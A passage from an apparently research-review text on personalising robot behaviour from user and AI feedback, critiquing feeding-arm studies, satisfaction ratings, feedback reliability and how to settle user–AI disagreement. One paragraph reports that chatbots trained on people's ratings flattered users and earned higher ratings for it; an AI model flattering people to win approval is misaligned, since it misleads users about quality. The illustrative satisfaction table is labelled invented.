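Reasons helped a lot, but the penalty alone did at least as well, and it requires nothing from the user. This may be because the network has to predict the reasons but doesn't have to base its reward on them, whereas the method for the coloured boxes links the two. Nayak and colleagues also gave the network a fixed set of measurements, so a reason about anything else couldn't have changed the reward in the right way.

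### Assigned preferences and people's own

In the user studies of FLEX, CRED and both of Merker's methods, the experimenters told participants which preferences to teach. This makes exact scoring possible, as with a scripted teacher, but it means none of the four studies shows that a robot learned what its user personally wanted.

Assigning a preference can also make the scores misleading. In CRED's delivery task, participants had to avoid asphalt and were told that grass might be less energy-efficient. They were not told that the reward used for scoring penalised asphalt 2.5 times as heavily as grass. Someone who disliked grass more than this ratio implies would have lowered CRED's score by answering honestly.

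The assigned preferences were also easy for a language model to guess. Almost everyone wants to keep coffee away from electronics and a lit candle away from tissues, so a single comment is enough for GPT-4o to infer the rest. A harder test would use a preference that contradicts the model's first guess, such as wanting the cup next to the laptop because the user can't reach anywhere else.

The same studies asked participants about workload or ease of use. Most measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which lower scores are better.

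| Study | Participants | Workload | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | 12 | Not reported | Highest for FLEX, but not significantly |
| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | 12 | 25.6 with the feature named, 28.1 without guidance; not significant | Not reported |
| Merker and colleagues, comparisons | 12 | 17.2 with both changes, 24.7 with neither; significant | Significantly easier with the feature named |
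| Tung and colleagues | 25 | 1.83 for CRED, 2.67 and 2.33 for the alternatives | 6.0 out of 7 for CRED, 4.5 and 5.0 for the alternatives |

The workload scores in the last row use a different scale from the rows above. In the comparison study, the whole reduction in workload came from naming the feature, since the new starting belief alone left workload at 25.1. Comparisons were also much less physically demanding than demonstrations, scoring 3.8 out of 100 compared with 31.7. These scores come from two separate groups of participants, whose overall workload didn't differ significantly.

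The method lowered effort, but participants didn't clearly prefer it. In the demonstration study, five participants preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its attempt, and two preferred no guidance. In the comparison study, participants ranked the two conditions with a named feature highest on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

All these ratings may underestimate the effort of teaching a robot at home, because participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Freeform Preference Learning comes closer to that situation by letting annotators choose their own criteria. But it combines their labels in one reward model, and its main results measure task performance, not whether each annotator got the behaviour they wanted.

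Researchers could test whether a robot has learned a user's personal preference without knowing the true reward. Each participant would teach the robot a preference of their own, and the researchers would keep some of that person's comparisons out of training. If the robot had learned something personal, a reward model trained on the participant's other comparisons would predict the held-out ones better than a reward model trained on someone else's comparisons.

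## Does refinement make users more satisfied with the robot?

The PrefCLM feeding study tests this question most directly. Ten people tried a physical robot arm that had trained on their own comments, and they rated it higher than a robot that had never received any. But the robot that received comments had also trained for twice as long, so it's unclear how much of the difference in ratings came from the comments. A few other studies have better controls, but their robots didn't have to retrain.

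### The feeding study

Wang and colleagues recruited seven men and three women, with an average age of 24.5, from the staff and students of a Chinese university. Each participant sat in a chair while a Kinova Jaco, an assistive robot arm, brought a spoon to their mouth.

The researchers had already trained a policy in simulation for 16 million steps, which took about eight hours. They used a standard hand-written reward that gives credit for getting food into the mouth and subtracts points for high speed, excessive force and spills. This pre-training made the arm safe enough to try, and the resulting policy later served as the baseline. From there, each participant went through the following steps:

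1. The participant said how they wanted the robot to feed them, for example slowly and carefully.
2. Ten language models turned this description into evaluation functions. The policy trained on the resulting preference labels for 4 million steps, or about two hours.
3. The participant tried the new policy on the real arm and commented on it. The models revised their functions, and the policy trained for another 4 million steps.
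4. The third step took place twice more, for three rounds of comments in all.

A separate copy of the pre-trained policy went through the same process with PrefEVO, the single-model alternative. Training took about eight hours per participant for each system, so participants could leave and return for the next round.

At the end, each participant tried the PrefCLM, PrefEVO and pre-trained robots three times each, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each trial they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They also rated how personalised the PrefCLM and PrefEVO robots were.

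Satisfaction was highest with PrefCLM and lowest with the pre-trained robot. PrefCLM's lead over PrefEVO was statistically significant for both satisfaction and personalisation (p < 0.01). The paper plots the average ratings but doesn't state them, so it's hard to say how large the improvement was. According to Wang and colleagues' project page, participants said in interviews that PrefCLM's movements were more natural and better adapted to them.

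This is fairly good evidence that a group of ten models uses comments better than PrefEVO does, since both systems had the same amount of training and the same number of comment rounds. It is much weaker evidence that the comments themselves made people more satisfied.

### Why the ratings don't isolate the comments

The study did not include a robot trained with the AI teacher but without the later comments. The only robot without comments was the pre-trained one, which also had no AI teacher, no description of what the participant wanted, and 16 million fewer training steps. Any of these differences could explain its lower ratings.

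The extra training may have contributed a lot to participants' satisfaction. According to the paper's appendix, the pre-trained policy could bring the spoon within a certain distance of the mouth, which left plenty of room for improvement. The published evaluation function for this task rewards smooth movement, low force and a steady spoon, which nearly everyone would like. Eight more hours of training on such criteria might have pleased participants even without their feedback.

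Even with a random order, participants may also have guessed which robot was which. Someone who had asked for a curved path in every round would probably notice that one of the three final robots still came straight at them. They might then have rated it lower for not following their requests, or rated the robots they had helped to train more generously.

#### The statistical test

Wang and colleagues compared the ratings with two-sample t-tests, which assume that different people rated each robot. In fact the same ten people rated all three, and each person rated each robot three times. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers averaged those three ratings before testing. If they didn't, the test treated 30 ratings of each robot as 30 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a person's ratings of the same robot have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. The number of independent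 ratings they are worth is

$$n = \frac{30}{1+(3-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.7, the 30 ratings are worth only 12.5, and the test makes the result look more certain than it is.

The other error probably works in the opposite direction. Some people give high marks to everything, which adds noise to a two-sample test. A paired test uses the difference between each person's ratings of two robots, which cancels out this tendency. The correct p-value could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

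With ten people, a paired test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, measured on the differences between each person's two ratings. For half a standard deviation, the chance falls to about 29 per cent, and raising it to 80 would take 34 people. The study found a significant difference, so the small sample isn't a reason to dismiss the result. But small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, so a larger study would probably find a smaller difference.

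#### Who was in the chair

Wang and colleagues don't report that any participant needed help with eating. Someone with paralysis can't lean back from a spoon that comes too fast or take hold of it, as a healthy student can, and might care much more about speed and much less about whether the path looks natural. Comments could help these users more, because a bad approach is worse for them, or less, because giving comments and waiting through hours of training is more tiring for them.

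### The missing comparisons

Each participant would need to try two more robots. One should train for the same time with the same AI teacher and the same opening description, but without any later comments. The other should train on comments from a different participant. The ratings in this table are invented to show what the comparisons would reveal:

| Robot | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 2.5 |
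| Extra training, no later comments | 3.3 |
| Extra training, another participant's comments | 3.8 |
| Extra training, own comments | 4.0 |

Here the whole process raises satisfaction by 1.5 points. The AI teacher, the opening description and the longer training account for 0.8 of this. Another 0.5 comes from comments that would have helped any user, such as a request to slow down near the mouth. Only 0.2 comes from fitting the robot to the individual. Researchers who compared only the first and last robots would find the full 1.5-point gain and could easily credit all of it to personalisation.

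The swapped comparison would have taken little extra work. By the end of the study, Wang and colleagues had ten PrefCLM policies, one per participant, and could have asked each person to try another participant's. This would have swapped the opening descriptions as well as the comments, which is acceptable if the question is whether the robot fits its user.

The swap is only informative if the two people want different things. If everyone asks for a slower spoon, each robot will suit everyone, and the ratings won't show whether the method can satisfy an unusual request. To avoid this, researchers could pair the participants whose comments differ most.

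Training the robot without later comments would take another six to eight hours per participant. The policy needs all 16 million steps for a fair test, but the first 4 million would be the same as in the version with comments. Asking for a satisfaction rating at every round would require no extra training. The ratings would show when satisfaction rose, but they couldn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of longer training.

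*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with language models, shows how a larger test could be run. Researchers brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers in an earlier study and asked whether they preferred models personalised for them. Each person used four models side by side and gave a first judgement before the conversations diverged, so that the comparison was fair. They also stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10.

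Robot researchers could use most of this method. The original ratings dated from 2023 and the new experiment from 2025, and a similar gap would make people less likely to recognise a robot they had trained. Every robot could start from the same position with the same food. Willingness to pay for the robot, or to use it again the next week, might also be a better measure than a five-point scale, because polite participants may rate everything highly.

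### Other studies that asked users

Few other studies can be compared with PrefCLM's. Li and colleagues describe the evaluation of personalised robots as fragmented, with some researchers measuring task success, some using automatic preference scores and some asking users. Even when researchers ask users, the raters often aren't the people who gave the feedback, or they rate something other than the robot's behaviour.

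#### Feedback without retraining

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani et al., 2025) also studied assisted feeding, with a better-controlled comparison. The robot plans each bite by solving a set of constraints, including fixed safety constraints written by engineers, such as avoiding collisions. Many plans usually satisfy the safety constraints, so the robot uses the user's feedback to choose among the safe plans.

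Some of the personal constraints rely on a language model. To choose a dipping sauce, the robot sometimes asks the user which one they want with the next bite. The language model summarises the answers so far and later uses that summary to predict whether the user would enjoy a given sauce with the food on the plate. Each new answer can change the summary, so the user is correcting the AI's criteria, much as in PrefCLM. The robot learns other preferences as numbers, such as how much the user minds the arm blocking their view.

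In an online study, sixty people rated the system's choices and those of a version that didn't personalise, in random order, before and after giving feedback. After giving feedback on a first meal, they preferred the personalised choices (p < 0.005). Longer training can't explain this, because the robot doesn't retrain a movement policy. The system had no information about a participant before the first meal, so a preference that appears only afterwards very probably comes from the feedback.

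However, participants judged choices on a screen, and no robot fed them. It's easy to tell from a web page whether a robot has picked the right sauce, but not whether a spoon approaches gently. Silver and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, which moved the plate so it wouldn't block the user's view, then did the same with a drink it hadn't handled before. This demonstration covered five meals, four of them simulated, and didn't test satisfaction.

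In the small quadruped study by Clark and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to the walks shaped by their rankings than to the language model's suggestion without any feedback, a control that the PrefCLM study lacks. Together with the sauce study, these results suggest that feedback makes people more satisfied when the robot can act on it straight away.

#### Feedback from a crowd

The largest study of repeated refinement involved Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures as it talks. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write code for gestures to go with 50 short phrases, such as greetings and apologies. Fifty people watched videos of the gestures, rated them from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add comments. The researchers used this feedback to refine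 the model, then showed the new gestures to 50 new people. In all, there were five rounds and 250 raters.

The researchers added a summary of the ratings and comments to the model's prompt and fine-tuned it on pairs of gestures to favour the one with the higher ratings. By the fifth round, ratings were significantly higher than in the first on all three measures and for every type of phrase (p < 0.001). The relevance rating for encouragement gestures rose from 2.00 to 2.78, while the largest gain in expressiveness was 0.32. Many people still weren't impressed, as only about half the ratings in the final round were above 3.

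Most of the improvement came in the second round, and ratings then fell before recovering. The comments in the prompt seem to account for most of the improvement. In a separate test, adding them to the original model's prompt produced large gains without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model without the comments used the same four or five gestures for everything.

Lee and colleagues averaged the feedback over all the raters, and nobody rated a robot that had learned from their own comments. The results therefore show that feedback can make a robot more appealing to people in general, but it may have made the robot less appealing to some individuals. After the first round, some comments discouraged arm movements, and the model largely stopped using Pepper's arms, so anyone who had liked the big gestures would have found the second version worse. Something similar could happen with a feeding arm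 if a care home pooled its residents' comments.

The same limitation applies to the 17 of 20 votes for the humanoid jump from Yu and colleagues.

#### Ratings of resemblance

*Drive My Way* (2026) covers personalised driving in simulation. For each style of instruction, GPT-5 proposed how much weight the car's reward should give to safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts then revised these weights. With the revised weights, the car averaged 7.7 metres per second under aggressive instructions and 6.2 under conservative ones. When every style had the same weights, the averages were 7.9 and 7.8.

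The revised rewards changed how the car drove, but the experiments don't compare GPT-5's weights before and after the experts' changes. The human ratings concern a different part of the system, which learns a driver's habits from recordings. Ten evaluators scored how closely the car's driving resembled that of four drivers. The system averaged 8.2 out of 10, compared with 4.7 for an earlier method.

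How closely a robot's behavior resembles the user's own is reasonable to measure, but it isn't a measure of satisfaction. Someone who drives fast may want a calmer ride as a passenger, and someone who uses a feeding arm may not want it to feed them the way they used to feed themselves.

#### Ratings of rules

The ten adults with paralysis in the study by Shankar and colleagues come closest to the people who would use a feeding arm. When they rated the rules a language model had written from their comments, they largely agreed that the settings were appropriate and said they would be willing to use a robot that followed the rules.

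The participants never saw a robot follow the rules and had no other set of rules for comparison. The paper's figure of 86.7 per cent agreement measures how often two participants' answers were within one point of each other, not how satisfied they were. It would be just as high if everyone had been equally unhappy.

The study also found that commenting had little advantage over a simple questionnaire. Choosing settings from a form took about two minutes less than commenting. Participants rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding, but slightly worse on average for effort and frustration. Shankar and colleagues attribute the worse scores to one participant who was tired from making pairwise comparisons just beforehand. If a robot has only three settings to adjust, a form may work nearly as well as a language model.

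*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) has a similar gap. Participants described how a robot should move in the situations shown in several images, and two language models turned the descriptions into rules and numerical preferences. The participants rated the relevance of the rules and the clarity of the explanations, but the researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately. A user could easily approve of a rule such as "keep further away from people" and then find that a robot following it blocks the corridor.

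Participants rated the robot's learning in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* and in the comparison study by Merker and colleagues, but the experimenters had told them which preference to teach.

#### What a single rating leaves out

Even in a well-controlled study, a satisfaction rating reflects how the whole trial went and doesn't show which of the robot's actions the user responded to. *Toward Personalized Social Robots for Child Well-being* (2026) makes this point about questionnaires that users fill in after a session with a robot.

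In the feeding study, a participant might rate their satisfaction a 4 because they love the robot's new curved path but dislike how long it takes. Another might give a 4 to a robot that still comes straight at them but no longer shakes. It would help to ask about each participant's specific complaint as well as their overall satisfaction. If the path is now less direct but the user is no happier, the robot has learned the preference they stated without learning what they wanted.

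### When the rating is the reward

A robot meant to satisfy users could learn directly from their satisfaction ratings. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested this alongside two measures of behaviour in a field study at a Japanese shopping mall. Sota, a talking robot 28 centimetres tall, gave directions and chatted with visitors, and had more than 1,400 encounters over 12 days. A language model wrote what Sota said, while the learning program chose its speaking speed (slow, normal or fast) and whether its replies were concise or detailed.

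The program used Thompson sampling, a method for trying out options while increasingly favouring the ones that work. For each of the six speaking styles, it keeps a probability distribution for the chance of success, which in the simplest case is

$$\text{Beta}(1+\text{successes},\ 1+\text{failures})$$

Before each conversation, the program draws a random number from each of the six distributions and uses the style with the highest draw. It usually picks a style with a good record, but it still occasionally tries one with few trials, because that style's distribution is wide.

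The researchers ran the program with three definitions of success: the visitor gave a rating of at least 6 out of 7, ended the conversation with a farewell or thanks, or stayed for at least two exchanges. For comparison, they also had the robot choose its style at random. For each definition, the table shows the two styles the program used most, along with the success rates of the program and of random choice. The rates are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix.

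| Definition of success | Styles used most | Success with learning | Success with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | Normal and detailed (50%), normal and concise (20%) | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Farewell or thanks | Normal and concise (31%), fast and concise (24%) | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| Two or more exchanges | Slow and concise (42%), fast and detailed (25%) | 57.0% | 57.8% |

The three definitions led to different ways of speaking. Slow, concise speech was the favourite when the goal was to keep people talking. When the goal was high ratings, it earned one only 41 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for concise speech at a normal pace. A feeding arm could go wrong in the same way if its designers rewarded finished meals or short mealtimes and assumed that users would therefore be satisfied.

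Learning from ratings didn't produce a higher share of high ratings than choosing a speaking style at random (275 out of 480 against 261 out of 450). Song and colleagues consider the comparison unfair because the random condition ran mainly on holidays and the others mostly on weekdays. The visitors do seem to have differed. Fast and concise speech got a high rating 74 per cent of the time on the random days, the best of any style, but only 6 times out of 16 on the learning days, when the program mostly stopped using it.

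A program that had learned on weekdays would therefore have behaved wrongly at the start of the holidays. Any robot that learns one style for everybody has this problem, and ratings may also depend on whether the user is alone. When the robot spoke slowly and concisely, the odds of a high rating from a person on their own were about a fifth of those from a group. With normal, detailed speech, people on their own were no less likely to give a high rating. These estimates come from a statistical model with many terms and are only just significant, but they suggest that satisfaction ratings depend partly on who is with the user. Researchers who compare a feeding robot before and after refinement should keep the setting the same, since a participant might rate the same spoonful differently at a family lunch and in a laboratory.

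## How reliable is the feedback that does the correcting?

Every refinement method treats the user as the standard the AI should meet. There is no better standard for matters of taste, but a single comment, choice or correction is only a rough sign of what a person wants. People reward things they never mention, and they tolerate mistakes from a clumsy robot that they would correct in a good one. They also approve some updates that make a robot worse.

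### What people ask for and what they reward

A user might say that gentleness matters most but keep choosing the quicker approach when comparing clips. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how well people's stated priorities match their judgments of specific examples, using PRISM, a public dataset about chatbots rather than robots. In late 2023, 1,396 people rated how much they cared about seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then held about six conversations each and scored 29,347 answers from 21 language models, seeing up to four answers to the same question.

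Chen and colleagues tested whether people's stated priorities guided their scores, using a text measure for each quality. People who cared about factuality, for example, should have given extra credit to answers full of names and numbers. But people who ranked a quality one standard deviation higher gave an average of only 0.09 points out of 100 more credit for it, which is indistinguishable from zero. Length, which the survey hadn't asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to the scores. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on average.

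However, people who said they valued a quality did give higher scores to models that other participants had rated highly for it, so the text measures may have missed what people meant by "factual". Code that scores a robot's movement could also miss what a user means by "gentle", even if the user applies the word consistently.

Specific written feedback was more informative than people's priorities among the seven qualities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave more. Their priorities didn't predict this. This suggests that a comment such as "slow down just before my mouth" would help the feeding arm more than a ranking of comfort, speed and neatness.

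Even so, personal information barely helped to predict a person's next choice. Without any personal information, a model picked the answer the person had scored higher in 65.8 per cent of pairs. Adding the person's written requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain from any personal information, while a better general model raised it by 1.11. People did have different tastes, but six conversations were too few to measure them. Separate estimates of each person's tastes from two halves of their conversations were almost uncorrelated. A household robot would have a much longer history with its user, which might help.

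The follow-up experiment *PRISM-X* compared models trained on people's ratings with a model given only a description of the person. After seeing one answer from each of four models, participants chose the model trained on their own past ratings 31.8 per cent of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5 per cent, the generic model 22.0 per cent, and the one with a personal description in its prompt 17.7 per cent. The model with the personal description was chosen least often largely because its answers were shorter.

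Ratings therefore seem a better guide than descriptions, but they have a bias of their own. The models trained on ratings flattered people more, and people rated flattering answers higher than other answers of the same length. Users could similarly give a feeding arm high ratings for a graceful flourish that they tire of within a week.

### A better robot gets different corrections

Corrections also depend on the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and could push it whenever they thought it needed help. Each person watched 64 attempts and believed they were teaching the robot, although it was following a script. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent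 for the other half.

| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot and let its errors pass. They now suspect that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. People also stepped in earlier with the competent robot. When it took short, efficient paths, they first corrected it with 14 per cent of the path remaining, compared with less than 5 per cent for the weak robot.

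The study also varied legibility, which is how clearly a movement shows where the arm is going. A legible arm exaggerates its turn towards the target. Legible movement didn't make people significantly better at telling failures from successes, but with only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Legibility did affect how to interpret the pushes. People who pushed harder generally placed the shape slightly more precisely, but this link was weaker when the weak robot moved legibly than when it took efficient paths.

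Missed corrections do more harm than unnecessary ones if a program treats silence as approval. The weak robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. People did not correct about five of those or about 16 successful attempts, so about 26 per cent of the attempts they left alone were failures. The same calculation gives 1 per cent for the competent robot. The paper advises trusting silence less when a robot is competent, but the figures it reports, 4 per cent for the weak robot and 7 per cent for the competent one, don't fit its own rates of missed corrections.

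When refinement makes a robot more competent, the user's corrections may change even if their preferences don't. Someone may put up with a straight approach while the arm is spilling soup, then complain about it once the spilling stops. A program that compared the two periods could wrongly infer that the user's preferences had changed.

#### Learning from when people step in

One response is to use the timing of a correction as evidence of the person's goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising the same shape-placing task. They trained a model to predict when people step in from features of the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. To infer the goal from a correction, the program calculated, for each place the shape might belong, how likely a person would have been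 to step in at that moment if that place were the right one.

Before the push was over, combining the timing of a correction with where the person gripped the arm and which way they first pushed located the goal more accurately than using timing alone or grip and direction alone. This advantage disappeared when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the path, where timing made the estimate worse. Once the person had let go, timing did not improve the estimate, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

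Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into preference labels, so the user doesn't have to compare any clips. One set of labels ranks each point on the corrected path above the matching point on the path that the robot had planned. Another assumes that the person grew less and less happy until they intervened at time $t_c$, so each earlier moment $x_t$ has a higher value than the next:

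$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}) \quad \text{for } t < t_c$$

Across 876 corrections, labels from the corrected path worked well for finding the goal. Labels from before the intervention best predicted when the person would intervene, with an average error of about one second. Using both sets of labels worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections the program had not been trained on.

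Neither method has yet been used to train a robot, and neither accounts for the robot's past success. A program using them could still count a user's patience with a clumsy robot as approval. Both methods also require a user who can push the robot's arm.

### Can users tell whether an update helped?

In PrefCLM, the only check on a revised criterion is the user's trial of the retrained robot, so the correction relies heavily on the user's judgement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this kind of judgement with 280 people and a simulated agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. All participants knew the scoring rules. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves, and the program switched to the ready-made policy that best matched their corrections.

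Updates based on user feedback didn't always improve the agent. In a control group that received every update automatically, 74 per cent of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65 per cent improved its average over 18 boards. The other participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

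When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board they had corrected made the right choice only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the board with the biggest difference were right 72.7 per cent of the time. Seeing the corrected board did help people judge the agent on that board alone. They recognised 89.8 per cent of helpful updates there, compared with 77.7 per cent for people who saw the board with the biggest difference.

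People who saw the familiar board didn't notice its weakness. They were about as satisfied as people who saw the more revealing board, and they felt more strongly that their board showed how their feedback had changed the agent. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both boards.

A user who tries a feeding arm again in the same chair with the same food may not discover that the new approach works for bread but spills soup, or works only when the user sits upright. Looking at the familiar board has the same limitation. The program in the experiment used the scoring rules to find the most revealing board, but nobody has such rules for a person's taste. A program could instead look for the situation in which the old and new policies move the arm most differently. The user would then see the largest change and could decide whether it was an improvement.

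### Changing preferences and tired users

Few studies follow the same people as they use a robot repeatedly. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most research in public places covers isolated encounters or combines data from different users. The exceptions are small. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one person ran with a pace-setting robot five times, and most of the runner's ratings stayed about the same.

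Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, had six blind people walk through a museum with a guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, participants could deal with it themselves or press a button to have the robot speak to the people nearby. One participant had the robot speak 20 per cent of the time in the first week and 100 per cent in the next two. Another went from 0 to 57 per cent, then down to 12.5. Three relied on the robot heavily from the start.

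Some of these changes may reflect a change in surroundings rather than in preference. The participant whose use rose and fell liked to act alone except in noisy or crowded places, and the second week's routes were on a different floor. If a robot had learned from the second week that he wanted it to do the talking, it would usually have been wrong in the third.

General wishes seem to last longer than individual choices. In PRISM-X, 92 per cent of participants agreed that the description they had written two years earlier still reflected what they wanted from an AI. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time, or 59 per cent when their first preference had been slight. In *InterSocialBench* (2026), a test about how a companion robot should behave, only 43 of 99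 people gave the same top choice when a question was repeated. Because only one question was repeated, we can't tell whether the others had changed their minds or weren't paying attention.

How a program presents a choice can also change the answer. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) examined cases where someone chose one robot path in virtual reality and the other on a flat screen. On the screen, people tended to prefer shorter, straighter paths, including some that passed closer to the person. The researchers didn't test these differences statistically, but they are a reason for caution with the feeding arm, since a user might choose the straight approach in a video and then dislike it in the chair.

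Asking users more often would help to track these changes, but answering takes effort. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a good-or-bad rating is quick to give but carries so little information that the robot needs many of them. Even half an hour of comparisons was exhausting for the adults with paralysis in the study by Shankar and colleagues. If users stop correcting the robot because they are tired, a program that treats silence as approval will wrongly learn that the robot's behavior is acceptable.

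If the robot waits for the user to speak up, its settings can stop suiting them. Therapists who reviewed the robot's rules in that study pointed out that it wouldn't announce its actions less often as the user grew comfortable, unless the user asked. It might be worth interrupting the user occasionally to ask about a setting they chose months ago.

### When the user and the AI disagree

When the AI teacher and the user prefer different clips, the program can follow the user, weight the two answers by their estimated reliability, or ask again. The best choice depends on whether the question has a correct answer independent of what the user wants.

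#### Questions of fact

Suppose the question is which of two approaches spilled less soup. The user is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 70 per cent, their mistakes are independent, and neither approach was more likely to be the cleaner one beforehand. The user picks the first and the AI picks the second. Either the user is right and the AI is wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, or the reverse is true, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Since one of these must have happened, the probability that the user is right is

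$$P = \frac{0.24}{0.24+0.14} \approx 0.63$$

The program should favor the user's answer, but with less confidence than if the AI hadn't answered. It could train the reward model on a label of 0.63 instead of 1. If a second AI with the same accuracy agreed with the first, and its mistakes were independent, the probability that the user is right would fall to 0.42 and the program should favor the AIs' answer. A second copy of the same model should count for much less because it would share many of the first one's mistakes.

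The accuracy figures have to be specific to the kind of question being asked. A user can feel the spoon touch a lip that the camera can't see, but may be worse than the AI at judging which of two clips shows the faster movement. Mistakes in such visual comparisons may partly explain why volunteers' choices led to lower scores than a scripted teacher's in most of the ICPL tasks.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which collects people's views on what a robot should do, estimates each person's reliability from how consistently they answer repeated questions. This can identify careless answers, but it would be a poor way to compare a person with an AI, because an AI that makes the same mistake every time would receive full weight. For questions of fact, it is better to test both on examples with known answers.

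#### Questions of taste

The calculation doesn't work for deciding whether the curved approach is nicer than the straight one. It assumes the user and the AI are both reporting on the same independent fact, but here the fact is the user's own preference. The AI's 70 per cent usually measures how often it agrees with other people or a benchmark, so it isn't the probability that the AI is right about this user.

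Applying the formula anyway would work against people with unusual tastes. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer the straight approach and the AI always chooses it. The program might then treat the AI as 90 per cent accurate. When a user who is "right" 80 per cent of the time chooses the curve, the formula gives that choice a probability of only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, so the program would overrule the user about their own preference. If the AI were even better at predicting the majority, the formula would give the minority's choices an even lower probability.

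The user's 80 per cent can also be misleading. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most labellers chose the segment with the lower official score because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A researcher who used the official score to measure the labellers' reliability would count those choices as errors.

For questions of taste, then, the program should follow the user, and the AI's answer is useful only as a starting guess until the user has answered. But the user may have pressed the wrong button or been distracted, and asking again can catch this. If a person has a fixed preference and each answer matches it with probability $q$, independently of the others, two answers agree with probability

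$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The 68 per cent agreement after three days corresponds to a $q$ of 0.8, so a single answer would be wrong about the user's preference one time in five, and the majority of three answers about one time in ten. If the answers keep changing, the user may not care much either way, and the program can record a tie.

Answering a repeated question takes effort, so the program should repeat a question only when the answer has large consequences. It should confirm a comment that will change thousands of labels, but probably not a single label among thousands. The second question can also be clearer than the first. For instance, it can name the feature on which the clips differ, which improved people's feedback in the comparison study by Merker and colleagues.

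Many complaints mix fact and taste. If a user says the spoon came too fast and spilled, the program can use the camera and the AI's judgement to check whether it spilled. The user decides how fast is too fast, within safe limits.

### Where safety limits come first

Limits on force, speed near the face and collisions should override both the user and the AI. A user may ask for the spoon to move faster and the AI may agree, but that speed could still be dangerous. The limits belong in the robot's controller, which can block a movement whatever the policy chooses. A penalty in the learned reward isn't enough, because a large enough reward for speed can outweigh it.

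The system built by Shankar and colleagues separates users' preferences from safety limits. A user's comments can only select from a fixed list of settings, such as low, medium or high speed, and the robot's ordinary planning software keeps the movement within safe bounds. The language model writes ten sets of rules, and if none passes the structural check perfectly, the system stops and requests human review. Therapists also checked the chosen rules for physical risks. The researchers rely on the robot's hardware limits to prevent harmful collisions, but they haven't tested whether people feel safe when such rules govern a close-contact task such as feeding.

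Unlike a request to speed up, a user's request to stop or slow down should take effect at once, without the robot weighing it against the AI's opinion or asking again. Some of these requests will be unnecessary, like the corrections people gave to the competent robot in the shape-placing study, but an unnecessary stop delays the robot by only a few seconds.

Engineers and clinicians also have to avoid setting the limits too tightly. Someone who has trouble swallowing may need a slower pace, and a clinician should be able to set it. But if the same low limit applies to everyone, people who like to eat quickly can't, however much feedback they give.
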